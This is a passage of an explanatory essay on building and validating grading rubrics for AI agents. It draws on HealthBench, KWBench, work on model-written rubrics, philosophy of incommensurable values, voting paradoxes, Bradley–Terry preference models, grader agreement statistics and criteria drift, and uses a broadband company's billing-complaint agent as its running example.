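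The same rubric produced the feedback and the final scores, so the gain doesn't show that users would have preferred the revised software. Even the combination with the largest average gain, 19 points, scored lower than before on 31 of the 129 tasks.

The broadband company can easily use the first part of this method by showing handlers two acceptable replies to the same complaint and asking which they would send and why. A handler might choose the reply that explains how the company has stopped the double charge from recurring. Nobody had listed the lack of such an explanation as a fault, but including one could become a fifth weighted criterion.

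### HealthBench and its critics

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows how extensive a rubric written by experts can be. According to Zheng and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total positive points available.

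*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) reproduces the physicians' rubric for a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. A reply earns 10 points for telling her that staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise, and loses 10 for advising someone to pull strongly on the baby's head if the shoulders get stuck. The positive points add up to 75. HealthBench has no gate that fails a reply for dangerous advice, so a reply that met every positive criterion and also gave this advice would score 65 out of 75, or 87%.

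Average scores across conversations can also hide dangerous responses. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their performance still dropped by a third in the worst case. *GAPS* (2025) objects to how the physicians assigned points, because they had no transparent rationale for ranking one criterion above another.

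Physicians also disagreed about whether replies met the criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Vague, evaluative wording in a criterion made little difference. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, a company whose graders disagree should check that the test case contains the facts they need before rewriting the criteria again.

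In 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, based on clinicians' own conversations with an AI system. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut 15,079 conversations to 525, covering 26 specialties. The new rubrics contain 1,135 criteria, about two per conversation. The scoring adjusts for length because, as *InclusionMed* notes, the length of a reply can influence automatic graders. OpenAI's own ChatGPT for Clinicians had the best published score, 0.59, and *MDIA* warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models also issues the test.

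*Position* (2026) compared the new criteria with medical guidelines, setting aside 150 that weren't clinical. The guidelines supported 881 of the other 985 and contradicted 28. A physician may have good reasons to depart from a guideline, but a grader who sees only the criterion can't know them.

Dixit and Hosseini examined the criteria that list several behaviours. Some give full points to a reply that does "at least one of the following", and others only to a reply that does "all of the following". The researchers split each of these into separate criteria that shared its points, then had the same model grade the same replies again. In the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by about 8 points with one grading model and 16 with another. Splitting the "all" criteria raised scores by 19 points, because replies could now earn partial credit.

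The six models still ranked in the same order. A company that only wants to know which version of its agent is better may therefore not need to worry much about bundled criteria. But if it releases an agent only when replies score at least 75%, a shift of several points could change that decision. Separate criteria aren't always right either. If a reply may offer the customer either a phone call or a letter, it should get full points for offering one of them.

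### Problems that nobody mentions

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) relies much more heavily on gates. It contains 223 professional tasks, such as assessing an acquisition offer or negotiating a contract, and tests whether a model notices the real problem when the request doesn't mention it.

In one task, a manager wants a performance improvement plan for a talented engineer whose behaviour has driven three colleagues to quit. The files show that he alone looks after three critical systems and that he sued a previous employer for wrongful dismissal, so the plan may end up as evidence in court. If it requires him to "participate in code reviews", he can argue that his colleagues refused to cooperate. Among other things, the mandatory criteria require goals he can meet alone and rule out feedback from colleagues. All the leading models wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

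Maloo wrote down the likely wrong answers before testing any model and based the mandatory criteria on them. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" criteria and five "ideal" ones, and a grading model marks each one separately as met or not met. A response that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is 0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*, where *g* and *i* are the shares of the good-to-have and ideal criteria it meets. For example, a response that meets all the mandatory criteria, four of the good-to-have and two of the ideal scores 0.78.

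Claude Opus 4.6 did best, meeting all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks, though stronger models have come out since. On the tasks it passed, its average score was 82.6%. Responses that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, so polished work on the wrong problem would have earned considerable credit under an ordinary average.

The low pass rate partly reflects the number of mandatory criteria. A model that met each one 77% of the time, independently, would meet all five only 27% of the time. One of the five combines simple facts from the files, so a model may fail the task for a fairly trivial omission. Practitioners checked that the scenarios and the reasoning behind them were realistic, but Maloo alone chose the final criteria from drafts by several models. The published results are each model's best of three runs.

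The broadband company could test for this kind of failure with a few special cases. Suppose a customer asks why her bill includes $90 for a router. The agent refunds the charge, explains it and includes the ombudsman notice, so it scores 8 out of 8. But her account shows that somebody changed the delivery address the day before the order, so she may be a victim of fraud. The rubric for this case needs a third gate, which requires the agent to notice the changed address and escalate the complaint. The test complaint must not mention fraud, or it won't show whether the agent can spot the problem unprompted. Maloo had to rewrite some files because they gave hints like this, including one that described the terms of a contract as "surprisingly loose".

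### Rubrics written by models

The physicians working with Zheng and colleagues spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case and its criteria, and others spent 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. Few companies could spend that long on every kind of complaint, so it is natural to ask a model to write the rubric.

Ding's system has GPT-4o read a description of a type of task and write roughly five scoring dimensions for it, each with a weight and a described scale from 1 to 5. On web-browsing tasks, scores from a fixed generic rubric correlated at 0.51 with people's ratings. A template for the field raised this to 0.65, and the full system, with dimensions written for the task and some refinements to the scoring, reached 0.79 (its average over three sets of tasks was 0.77). But in another comparison, generic criteria reached 0.68 when the grader scored each step and made as many model calls as the full system,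 so the full system's advantage may be as small as 0.11.

Dhole and Agichtein compared criteria written by a model, Qwen3-14B, with the physicians' criteria from HealthBench. Given only the question, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of the criteria it wrote had no close match among theirs. When the researchers also gave it the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions, both figures fell to about 41%, although the model's criteria became more repetitive. The correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55.

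The rubrics that the model wrote from the question alone also gave strangely low scores. Replies written by physicians averaged 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics and −0.04 under the model's. One reason may be errors like the one in the rubric for the woman in labour. The model gave −5 points to the criterion "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so a reply lost points for doing the right thing. Anyone who read the rubric before using it would probably have caught this.

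Other mistakes are harder to spot because the criteria look sensible. *RubricBench* (2026) found that even the best method, which started from broad criteria supplied by people, recovered only 53.8% of the criteria people had written. In one example, human graders rejected a response because it didn't say that the request was infeasible. The model's rubric checked for particular software libraries instead, and the response passed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that graders' accuracy improved by about 27% when experts' criteria replaced models' criteria.

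A company's own preferences are even harder for a model to guess. A model asked to write a rubric for billing complaints would probably reward sympathy and an offer of compensation, because many companies want both. The broadband company has decided that a customer's tone doesn't affect the credit, and that a customer shouldn't get a fourth credit without a fault. An agent that followed this procedure could score lower under the model's rubric than one that gave $20 to every angry customer. A high correlation in Ding's tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the raters judged general web and programming tasks.

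A model can still save the company time by writing the first draft of the rubric. Dhole and Agichtein's results suggest giving it rubrics that staff have already approved for similar complaints, along with the procedure and the handlers' notes on the 50 replies. The handlers can then delete criteria they don't care about, merge duplicates and check that each penalty applies to something bad. When they grade the 50 replies again with the new rubric, they should look first at any reply they had rejected that now passes, because the rubric may still be missing the reason they rejected it.

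## Handling value judgements that resist numbers

When the broadband company's handlers grade their 50 replies again, they will probably still disagree about a few, however good the rubric is. Sometimes they will be reading a vague word differently, and a definition will settle the disagreement. In other cases a definition won't help, because the word can't be reduced to a list of features or because the handlers want different things for the customer.

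### What the disagreement is about

Suppose the rubric requires an apology to anyone who has waited "a long time" on hold, and two handlers disagree about whether 25 minutes is long. The phone log can't settle this because "long" is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of baldness, where counting the hairs of a man with thinning hair doesn't settle whether he is bald. The company can set a threshold, as it can for other vague words in its procedure. Whether the figure is 20 minutes or 25 matters little to the company, as long as everyone uses the same one.

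"Tactful" is harder to fix. Philosophers call it a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates, whereas "good" and "right" describe very little. Vayrynen (2016), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, groups "tactful" with "kind", "selfish" and "cruel". The idea comes from Bernard Williams, and *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection* explains it with the example of infidelity. Accusing someone of infidelity criticises her, but the accusation is false if she broke no agreement. Scanlon quotes Williams's remark that people who have acquired such a concept can agree on whether it applies to a new situation.

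For example, a customer says she paid late because she was in hospital, and the agent's reply opens with a list of her four late payments. The handlers call this tactless. They would change their minds if they learned she had asked for the list, so the judgement depends on facts. But the criterion "does not mention earlier late payments" would fail a reply to a customer who wanted the list, and would miss every other way of being tactless. The company should probably keep the word "tactless" in its criteria, attach a few pairs of tactful and tactless replies, and require graders to name the fact that makes a reply tactless.

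"Fair" is thick too, and it can also hide a conflict between two good aims. Suppose the company bills two customers twice in May. One of them has just lost her job and has spent a week worrying about the missing money. One handler would give her $50 out of generosity. Another would give both customers the $20 in the procedure, because the company made the same mistake with each. Both handlers know the facts and understand the words, so a definition or another record won't settle their disagreement.

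The company can find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking both handlers what would change their minds. If they would accept any agreed threshold, the word is only vague. If they would look for more facts about the case, or compare it with similar ones, they are probably applying a thick concept. If they agree on all of that and still want different outcomes, somebody has to choose between the two aims.

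### What a weight commits the company to

Companies often make such choices by weighting scores. Suppose the broadband company adds warmth to its rubric, and graders score explanation and warmth from 0 to 1. Two replies to a customer who was billed twice pass both gates. A goes through the bill line by line but sounds cold, so it gets 0.9 for explanation and 0.4 for warmth. B explains less but apologises graciously, so it gets 0.7 for explanation and 0.9 for warmth. If explanation has weight *w* and warmth has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 0.4 + 0.5*w* and B scores 0.9 − 0.2*w*.

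| Weight on explanation | Reply A | Reply B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.76 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.74 | A |

Reply A scores 0.2 higher than the other reply on explanation and 0.5 lower on warmth, so the two tie when one point of explanation is worth 2.5 points of warmth. This happens when *w*, the weight on explanation, is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. One point of explanation is worth about 2.3 points of warmth at a weight of 0.7, which puts A behind, and 4 points at a weight of 0.8, which puts A ahead.

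The company also commits to trading explanation against warmth at the same rate in every reply. With a weight of 0.7, a reply with a perfect explanation and only 0.2 for warmth would score 0.76, the same as B, though customers might find it barely civil. Small differences in grading can matter as much as the weight. If a grader gave B 0.8 for warmth instead of 0.9, B would drop to 0.73 and A would score higher at either weight.

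It is hard to defend choosing 0.7 over 0.8. The compliance manager might argue that a customer who understands her bill can challenge it, and the head of customer care might argue that people remember how a company treated them. Both are good reasons, but neither leads to a number. If the company valued explanation and warmth only as ways to reduce repeat complaints, it could use data to estimate how much each contributes. But a manager's belief that the company owes every customer an explanation, whatever the customer does next, isn't a prediction that data could test.

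The company can avoid some of this argument by first calculating the weight at which the order of A and B flips. Suppose the managers would accept any weight between 0.6 and 0.85. The order then depends on which of those weights they choose, so the company should treat A and B as unranked. If A had scored 0.8 for warmth, the order would have flipped at 0.33, so A would win at every weight the managers would accept and they wouldn't need to agree on one.

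The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens studied commensuration, the comparison of different things by a common metric, and saw it partly as a form of power. The weighted score turns a difference in kind between A and B into a difference in amount, 0.01 of a point. A manager who sees only the 0.76 can't tell whether the reply was cold or badly explained. Whoever sets the weight influences thousands of replies without reading any of them, and the weight looks technical enough that others leave it alone. Refusing to measure a quality has consequences too, since leaving warmth out of the company's rubric in practice gave it a weight of zero.

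### Whether the replies can be compared at all

Some philosophers doubt that the weight exists at all. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, describes three usual reactions to hard comparisons, such as whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Epistemicists think that one was more creative or that they were equal, even if nobody can discover which. Incomparabilists think that neither was more creative and that they were not equal either. Others think that "more creative" is vague, so it is neither true nor false that one was more creative or that they were equal.

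The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought some options are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

The same argument applies to the two replies. Suppose the agent adds the refund date to reply A. The new version, A+, is clearly better than A, but a manager who couldn't choose between A and B may still be unable to choose between A+ and B. If she is right, A and B were not equal. A weighted score can't represent her view, because at the weight where A and B tie, any improvement to A puts it ahead.

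Raz also thought that refusing to compare some goods is part of valuing them. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz held that only people who regard companionship and money as incommensurable are capable of companionship. Chang disputes this in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, partly because incomparability would then depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Still, Raz's example may explain why a customer could take a standard $30 bereavement credit as an insult.

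Chang agrees with Raz that one option may be neither better than, worse than nor equal to another, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. In *Hard Choices*, she argues that people wrongly expect values to behave like weights or lengths, which can only be more, less or equal. Lemon sorbet and apple pie give different kinds of pleasure, and a diner may find neither tastier, even after someone adds whipped cream to the pie. The diner isn't missing information, because she is the authority on how they taste to her. Two essays can likewise both deserve a B even though neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Chang calls such options "on a par", which she regards as a fourth way for things to compare.

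To show that such options are comparable, Chang imagines a row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She thinks that one small difference in creativity can't make comparable options incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". A similar argument would show that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed one by one.

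Many economists would look at what the managers do instead. According to the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, people's choices show what they prefer. If the managers send B, they have revealed a weight below 0.71, whatever they say about incomparable goods. But if they then choose a reply with 0.8 for explanation and 0.5 for warmth over one with 0.7 and 0.8, they have revealed a weight above 0.75. No single weight fits both choices. A defender of the theory could reply that the managers made a mistake or noticed some third quality, but somebody has to ask them for their reasons to find out.

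A person may also choose an option without judging it better than the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Amartya Sen's account of maximising, on which a choice is justified as long as the chosen option is no worse than the others. A manager who sends B on that basis hasn't claimed that it is better than A. Chang thinks this is too lenient if the options are truly incomparable. In her terms, a rational person can "pick" between equal options but can only "plump" for one of several incomparable options, which Chang does not count as a rational choice.

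The company can act without settling this debate. Chang points out that people can rank things without a common unit. They can see, for example, that a lifetime's achievement contributes more to well-being than a slice of apple pie does. In the same way, managers can reject a reply that insults a customer, even if it contains one more line of explanation than the alternative. Only the close cases are difficult, and some of those will be misunderstandings. Chang argues that every comparison must be made in some respect, so when two managers disagree about which reply is "better", one may mean more useful to a customer who goes to the ombudsman, and the other may mean more likely to keep her as a customer.

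### Three managers without a ranking

Even if each manager can compare the replies, the group may not be able to. Suppose two managers give explanation a weight of 0.8 and the third gives it 0.5. The average is 0.7, which none of them thinks is right. At that weight the company sends B, although two of the three managers prefer A.

Voting can fail as well. Add a reply C, three plain sentences that a customer can read in ten seconds, and suppose the managers rank the replies like this:

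| Manager | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | A | B | C |
| Customer care | B | C | A |
| Operations | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each manager's ranking is consistent, a problem the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. If the managers vote on A and B first and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins, and if they start with A and C, B wins.

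It isn't clear how often cycles would occur in a company. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that the probability of a cycle quickly approaches one as more people give their preferences. But *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles when it compared four models on 253 items. It acknowledges that larger and more varied comparisons make cycles more likely, and recommends checking for faulty metrics before blaming the preferences. A company choosing between only two versions of a procedure can't get a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three options.

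A majority can also contradict itself about a single case. Under the company's procedure, a customer gets $40 instead of $20 if the company promised in writing to correct a fault and did not. Suppose it wrote to a customer that it would "look into this and put things right where we can", then refunded the double charge but left in place a late fee that the charge had caused.

| Manager | Did we promise to correct the fault? | Did we leave it uncorrected? | Credit |
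|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Yes | Yes | $40 |
| Customer care | Yes | No | $20 |
| Operations | No | Yes | $20 |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | $20 |

Each manager has applied the procedure correctly, but most of them think the company broke a promise, and most think the customer should get only $20. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma. If the company gave an agent all three majority answers as an example, the agent would learn that a customer should get $20 for a broken promise, which contradicts the procedure.

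The managers could vote only on the two questions and let the procedure set the credit at $40, an amount that two of them oppose. Or they could vote only on the amount, which would leave the agent with no reason to apply to the next case. Voting on the questions is probably better, because an agent needs reasoning it can reuse. The managers should choose the method before they know which result it will give.

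### Ways of reaching a decision

The company's gates remove some trade-offs, since no amount of warmth makes up for a wrong refund. This resembles what the philosopher James Griffin called trumping, in which any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. Trumping is too strong for warmth and explanation, because it would let the smallest gain in one outweigh any loss in the other. A minimum for each, as in Ding's system, is more plausible. But if the minimum were 0.3, for example, A and B would both exceed it, so gates can't choose between them. Gates can also conflict, if one requires a full explanation and another prohibits mentioning a fraud investigation.

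Another approach is to show managers many pairs of replies and work out scores from their choices. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train language models on people's preferences. It gives each reply a hidden score *r*, and the probability that someone chooses B over A is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_B − *r*_A)).

If the managers choose B over A 70% of the time, B's score is higher than A's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If they also choose A over another reply 70% of the time, the model predicts that they will choose B over that reply about 84% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score does not change the predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns that a score fitted this way is a proxy based on comparisons, not an absolute measurement.

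With this method, managers don't have to choose a weight, but it assumes that one number per reply can explain their choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several consequences. The basic model has no ties, so managers must choose even when two replies are on a par. It combines every quality into one number, and longer replies tend to get higher scores. It also assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people break this pattern when different qualities decide different comparisons.

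The three managers' votes violate the assumption. The exact test in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) requires the log odds to add up to zero around every cycle. Here, the odds are two to one for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, so the total is 3 ln 2, or about 2.1. If the company fits the model anyway, all three replies get the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair, although the managers split two to one each time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* explains that a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks options as a Borda count would. A Borda count gives each option a point for every option below it on each person's list, and here it also produces a three-way tie.

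A good fit doesn't guarantee good judgement either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that a consistent habit, such as favouring familiar formats or short answers, can fit the model perfectly. The score then includes the habit and can reverse the order the managers would choose with full attention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that people may reward a confident but wrong answer. If the company uses pairwise choices, somebody should therefore read a sample of the winning replies.

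The company could also keep a casebook of close decisions. Each entry would contain the facts, the replies or credits the managers considered, their choice and their reason. For the customer who had lost her job, the entry might say that she got $20 because the company can't ask every customer about their circumstances and shouldn't give more to those who happen to mention them. The agent can apply this reason to a case about illness or divorce, which it couldn't do with the amount alone.

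A casebook also stops the company from drifting towards worse work. Suppose the company uses A+ as its model reply. A new manager replaces it with B, which is no worse, and her successor replaces B with A, which is no worse than B. Each change seems reasonable, but the company ends up with A, which everyone agrees is worse than A+. Philosophers discuss the same problem with careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John Broome's view that someone who chooses law over a musical career has also rejected any less successful musical career, and should keep to that unless she is willing to disown her earlier choice. Similarly, a manager who wanted to switch to A would see in the casebook that the company had already preferred A+, and would have to explain why that was a mistake.

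But precedents can mislead an agent. It may match a new case to an earlier one because both mention "redundancy", and miss that the earlier customer had caused the error herself. Two precedents may conflict, and an early mistake may affect hundreds of later decisions. Each precedent therefore needs a note of which facts mattered and an owner who can overrule it.

The company can also give one person authority over the standard, for example the head of complaints. This avoids voting cycles, because one person can have a consistent ranking. Her authority comes from the company making her responsible for choosing, so she doesn't need to know that 0.7 is the right weight, which perhaps nobody knows. Chang's account of hard choices gives her some support. When two options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one, and the commitment gives her a reason to make the same choice next time.

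Her personal taste or her budget could become the standard. If the company judges her partly on how much she gives away in credits, she may come to see generosity as unfair. She should have to publish her reasons and take challenges from handlers, and she should have no power over the legal gates. She also needs a deputy so that decisions don't wait whenever she is on holiday.

Finally, the company can leave some decisions to people case by case, as it already does after a death in the family. This would work poorly for common cases. If managers reviewed a tenth of the 400 weekly complaints and spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take ten hours a week. Different managers would probably treat similar customers differently, and a tired one might approve whatever the agent suggested. The question sent with each case should state the conflict between generosity and equal treatment, or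 managers may only check the arithmetic.

The broadband company will probably need most of these methods. It could apply gates and minimums to every reply, use pairwise choices to compare versions of the agent, and send recurring close cases to the head of complaints. Her decisions would go into the casebook, and managers would still decide the bereavement cases one by one.

### When to keep a disagreement on record

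Averaging works well when people are estimating the same fact and their mistakes are independent. If five handlers estimate how long a customer waited and there is no log, their average is probably better than most of their individual guesses. But averaging works badly when people want different things. If ten people rate a reply from 1 to 5, five might give it 1 because it sounds cold and five might give it 5 because it explains everything. The average is 3, the rating for a mediocre reply, although nobody thought it was mediocre.

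If people still disagree after the company has checked the facts and the wording, it should keep their separate verdicts, especially if the disagreement follows their roles. If compliance staff keep choosing A and customer care staff keep choosing B, the company has learned something about its own aims. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal the different groups behind a mixed set of preferences, and that identifying the groups requires people to rank three or more options. The company can avoid part of this problem by recording who made each choice and why.

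The company should also record a minority view when the minority fears serious harm. Suppose nine handlers like a friendly joke in a reply, and one says the joke mocks customers who struggle with English. The reply's average score would still be high. The handler who objects may be wrong, but the company can find out by asking some of those customers. If it rejects her objection, it should still include the objection in the casebook, because later complaints may show that she was right.

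The agent needs one instruction even when its managers haven't agreed. The head of complaints can choose B for now, record that compliance preferred A, and set a date to review the results. A grader who prefers A then knows that B is the current standard and can mark replies against it without pretending to agree. The company can separately measure how often graders give the same verdict.

### Whose judgement counts

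In all these examples, the people deciding have worked for the company. Managers know the budget, the law and the complaints that reached them, but much less about customers who gave up after an hour on hold or never noticed the second charge. Those customers don't appear in the complaint records. A standard that managers write alone may therefore suit people who complain early, write well and know what to ask for.

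Handlers see more of customers' reactions than managers do, and they may know that a reply their managers consider tactful often makes customers ring back to ask what it means. People who share a thick concept such as tact may agree on how it applies to new cases, but managers and customers may not share the same one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that the judges' choices used to train models depend on their instructions, cultural context and time pressure.

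The company could show A, B and C to 30 customers who have had billing errors, including some who never complained and some who read English with difficulty. It should record their choices separately from the managers' choices. Customers shouldn't simply outvote managers, because a customer judging her own case has a reason to favour a large credit, and other customers may pay for it through higher prices. But if most of the 30 customers choose C, the three plain sentences, they prefer it to both of the replies the managers have been arguing about.

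## Checking that graders agree

Before the broadband company relies on its rubric, two experienced handlers should use it to grade the same replies separately. If they often disagree, an agent's score depends partly on who graded it, and an AI grader has no consistent verdicts to learn from. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the company that makes Claude, says that for every task in an evaluation, two experts working independently should reach the same verdict and be able to pass the task themselves.

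The handlers must not confer until they have finished grading. A handler who knows that a senior colleague failed a reply will look for a fault and probably find one. If two handlers discuss each reply, they may agree on everything, but the company won't learn whether they would have reached the same verdicts by applying the written standard separately.

Agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right. Both handlers may believe that the late-payment fee is still $12 and pass the same wrong refunds. But checking agreement first makes sense because it takes two people an afternoon and shows where the wording is unclear before anyone relies on it.

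### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose the two handlers grade 100 replies with these invented results.

| | Second handler passes | Second handler fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First handler passes | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| First handler fails | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The two handlers agree on 80 replies, but they would often agree even without reading them, because both pass most replies. If the first passed a random 82% of replies and the second a random 78%, both would pass 0.82 × 0.78, or about 64%, and both would fail 0.18 × 0.22, or about 4%, so they would agree on about 68% by chance.

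In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa, that allows for this. It divides the agreement the graders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Many researchers use labels that Landis and Koch suggested in 1977, such as "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. Landis and Koch admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary. With only 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval here runs from about 0.15 to 0.60, so a kappa of 0.45 on a second batch wouldn't be good evidence that agreement had improved.

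The same table also shows that the two handlers agree least on bad replies, which are mainly what the company wants graders to catch. They gave 40 fail verdicts between them, and only 20 of those (ten replies, counted once for each handler) had a matching verdict from the other. So when one handler failed a reply, the other also failed it half the time. For passes, the matching share is 87.5%.

Kappa is misleading when nearly every reply passes. If two graders each misjudge 10% of replies at random, whether the reply is good or bad, they agree 82% of the time on any batch. When half the replies are bad, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. When only 5% are bad, chance agreement rises to about 76% and kappa falls to 0.25, even though the graders are just as careful. A company whose agent has improved may therefore see kappa drop and wrongly blame the rubric.

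The company can avoid this by reporting agreement on passes and agreement on failures separately, next to kappa, and by adding bad replies to the batch. It can take them from older versions of the agent, or have a handler plant realistic mistakes. Kappas from batches with different shares of bad replies aren't comparable, so that share should stay the same from one check to the next.

The 20 replies on which the handlers split are more useful than any of these numbers. The company should calculate agreement for each criterion separately, because one bad criterion can cause most of the splits. For example, the handlers might disagree on 11 of the 20 about "gives the reason for the decision", because one accepts "a billing error" as a reason and the other wants the reply to mention the two May charges. The company can add a sentence to the criterion saying which is required, then have the handlers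 grade a fresh batch. Other splits may come from a missing record or, as with the two customers billed twice, from different views of what is fair.

### How far professionals differ when nobody checks

Most organisations have never run this test and would probably overestimate how closely their graders agree. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes noise audits, which measure how much professionals' judgments vary when they assess the same cases independently. At one insurance company, underwriters set premiums for the same realistic risks. Executives had expected two underwriters to differ by around 10%, but the median difference was 55% of the pair's average, equivalent to quotes of $9,500 and $16,700. For claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, it was 43%.

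The book also reports a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The judges were unanimous on whether to impose prison in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by nearly four years on average.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein separate several sources of this spread. Some judges are harsher than others overall, some are harsh only towards particular kinds of offender, and the same person varies from one occasion to the next. When software developers estimated the same task on two different days, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

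The insurance company is anonymous, so outsiders can't check its figures, and professionals who work from a written summary lack the colleagues and context that might bring their judgments closer together. The underwriters and judges also chose amounts, which leave more room to differ than a pass or a fail. Still, nobody at the insurance company seems to have noticed the disagreement in ordinary work, because each customer normally got a quote from only one underwriter.

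The broadband company is in the same position, since one handler answers each complaint. It could run an audit in a day by asking five handlers, before they see the new procedure, what credit they would give in ten old cases. To measure how much each handler varies, it could give them three of the cases again a month later, mixed in with their normal work. If each handler's answers vary over time as much as they differ from other handlers' answers, the cause is probably haste or fatigue, and rewriting the standard won't help much.

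### Criteria that change during grading

Checks of agreement assume that the criteria stay fixed while people grade, but the criteria often change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift. They watched nine experienced programmers use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a model's outputs and then writes automatic checks for them. The participants graded outputs in which a model had picked out names from tweets.

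Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria once they saw kinds of mistake they hadn't foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the entries were proper nouns. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

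Participants could also mean different things by the same criterion. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one meant that the model shouldn't list Nike at all, and another that it should list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash sign, so it matched the second person's grades but not the first's. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave scores from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, averaging just under 4.

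Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22: people need criteria to grade outputs, but they need to grade outputs to discover their criteria. They compare this with teachers who change a marking scheme as they see which mistakes students make. They doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. That is plausible, but the sessions were too short for the study to show it.

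Later in the same year, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after reading outputs, particularly criteria about formatting and readability. But it raises the question of whether this is real drift or a reaction to the particular outputs in front of them. The difference matters to a company, but it is hard to see from the outside because either way somebody is revising a criterion. A handler who adds "explains how we have stopped the error recurring" has learned something about good replies, while one who stops minding that replies never name the bill, because the agent never names it, has adopted the agent's behaviour as the standard.

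Handlers can tell them apart by trying the revised criterion on replies the agent didn't write. If they would still fail a new colleague's reply for leaving out the bill, they should restore the old criterion. The company should also number each version of the rubric and regrade earlier replies whenever it changes. Otherwise, a rise in the pass rate from 72% to 81% may only mean that the graders became more lenient halfway through. Drift is another reason to start from real replies, as the company did with its first 50. One EvalGen participant who hadn't done so said the tool should make everyone look at 20 first.

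### What experts agreed on in GDPval

*GDPval*, a test that OpenAI released in September 2025, shows how much experts agree about AI's work on carefully prepared tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task included a request, usually some reference files, and a human expert's finished work. A task took an expert seven hours on average, and about five people reviewed each one.

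For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. A single comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

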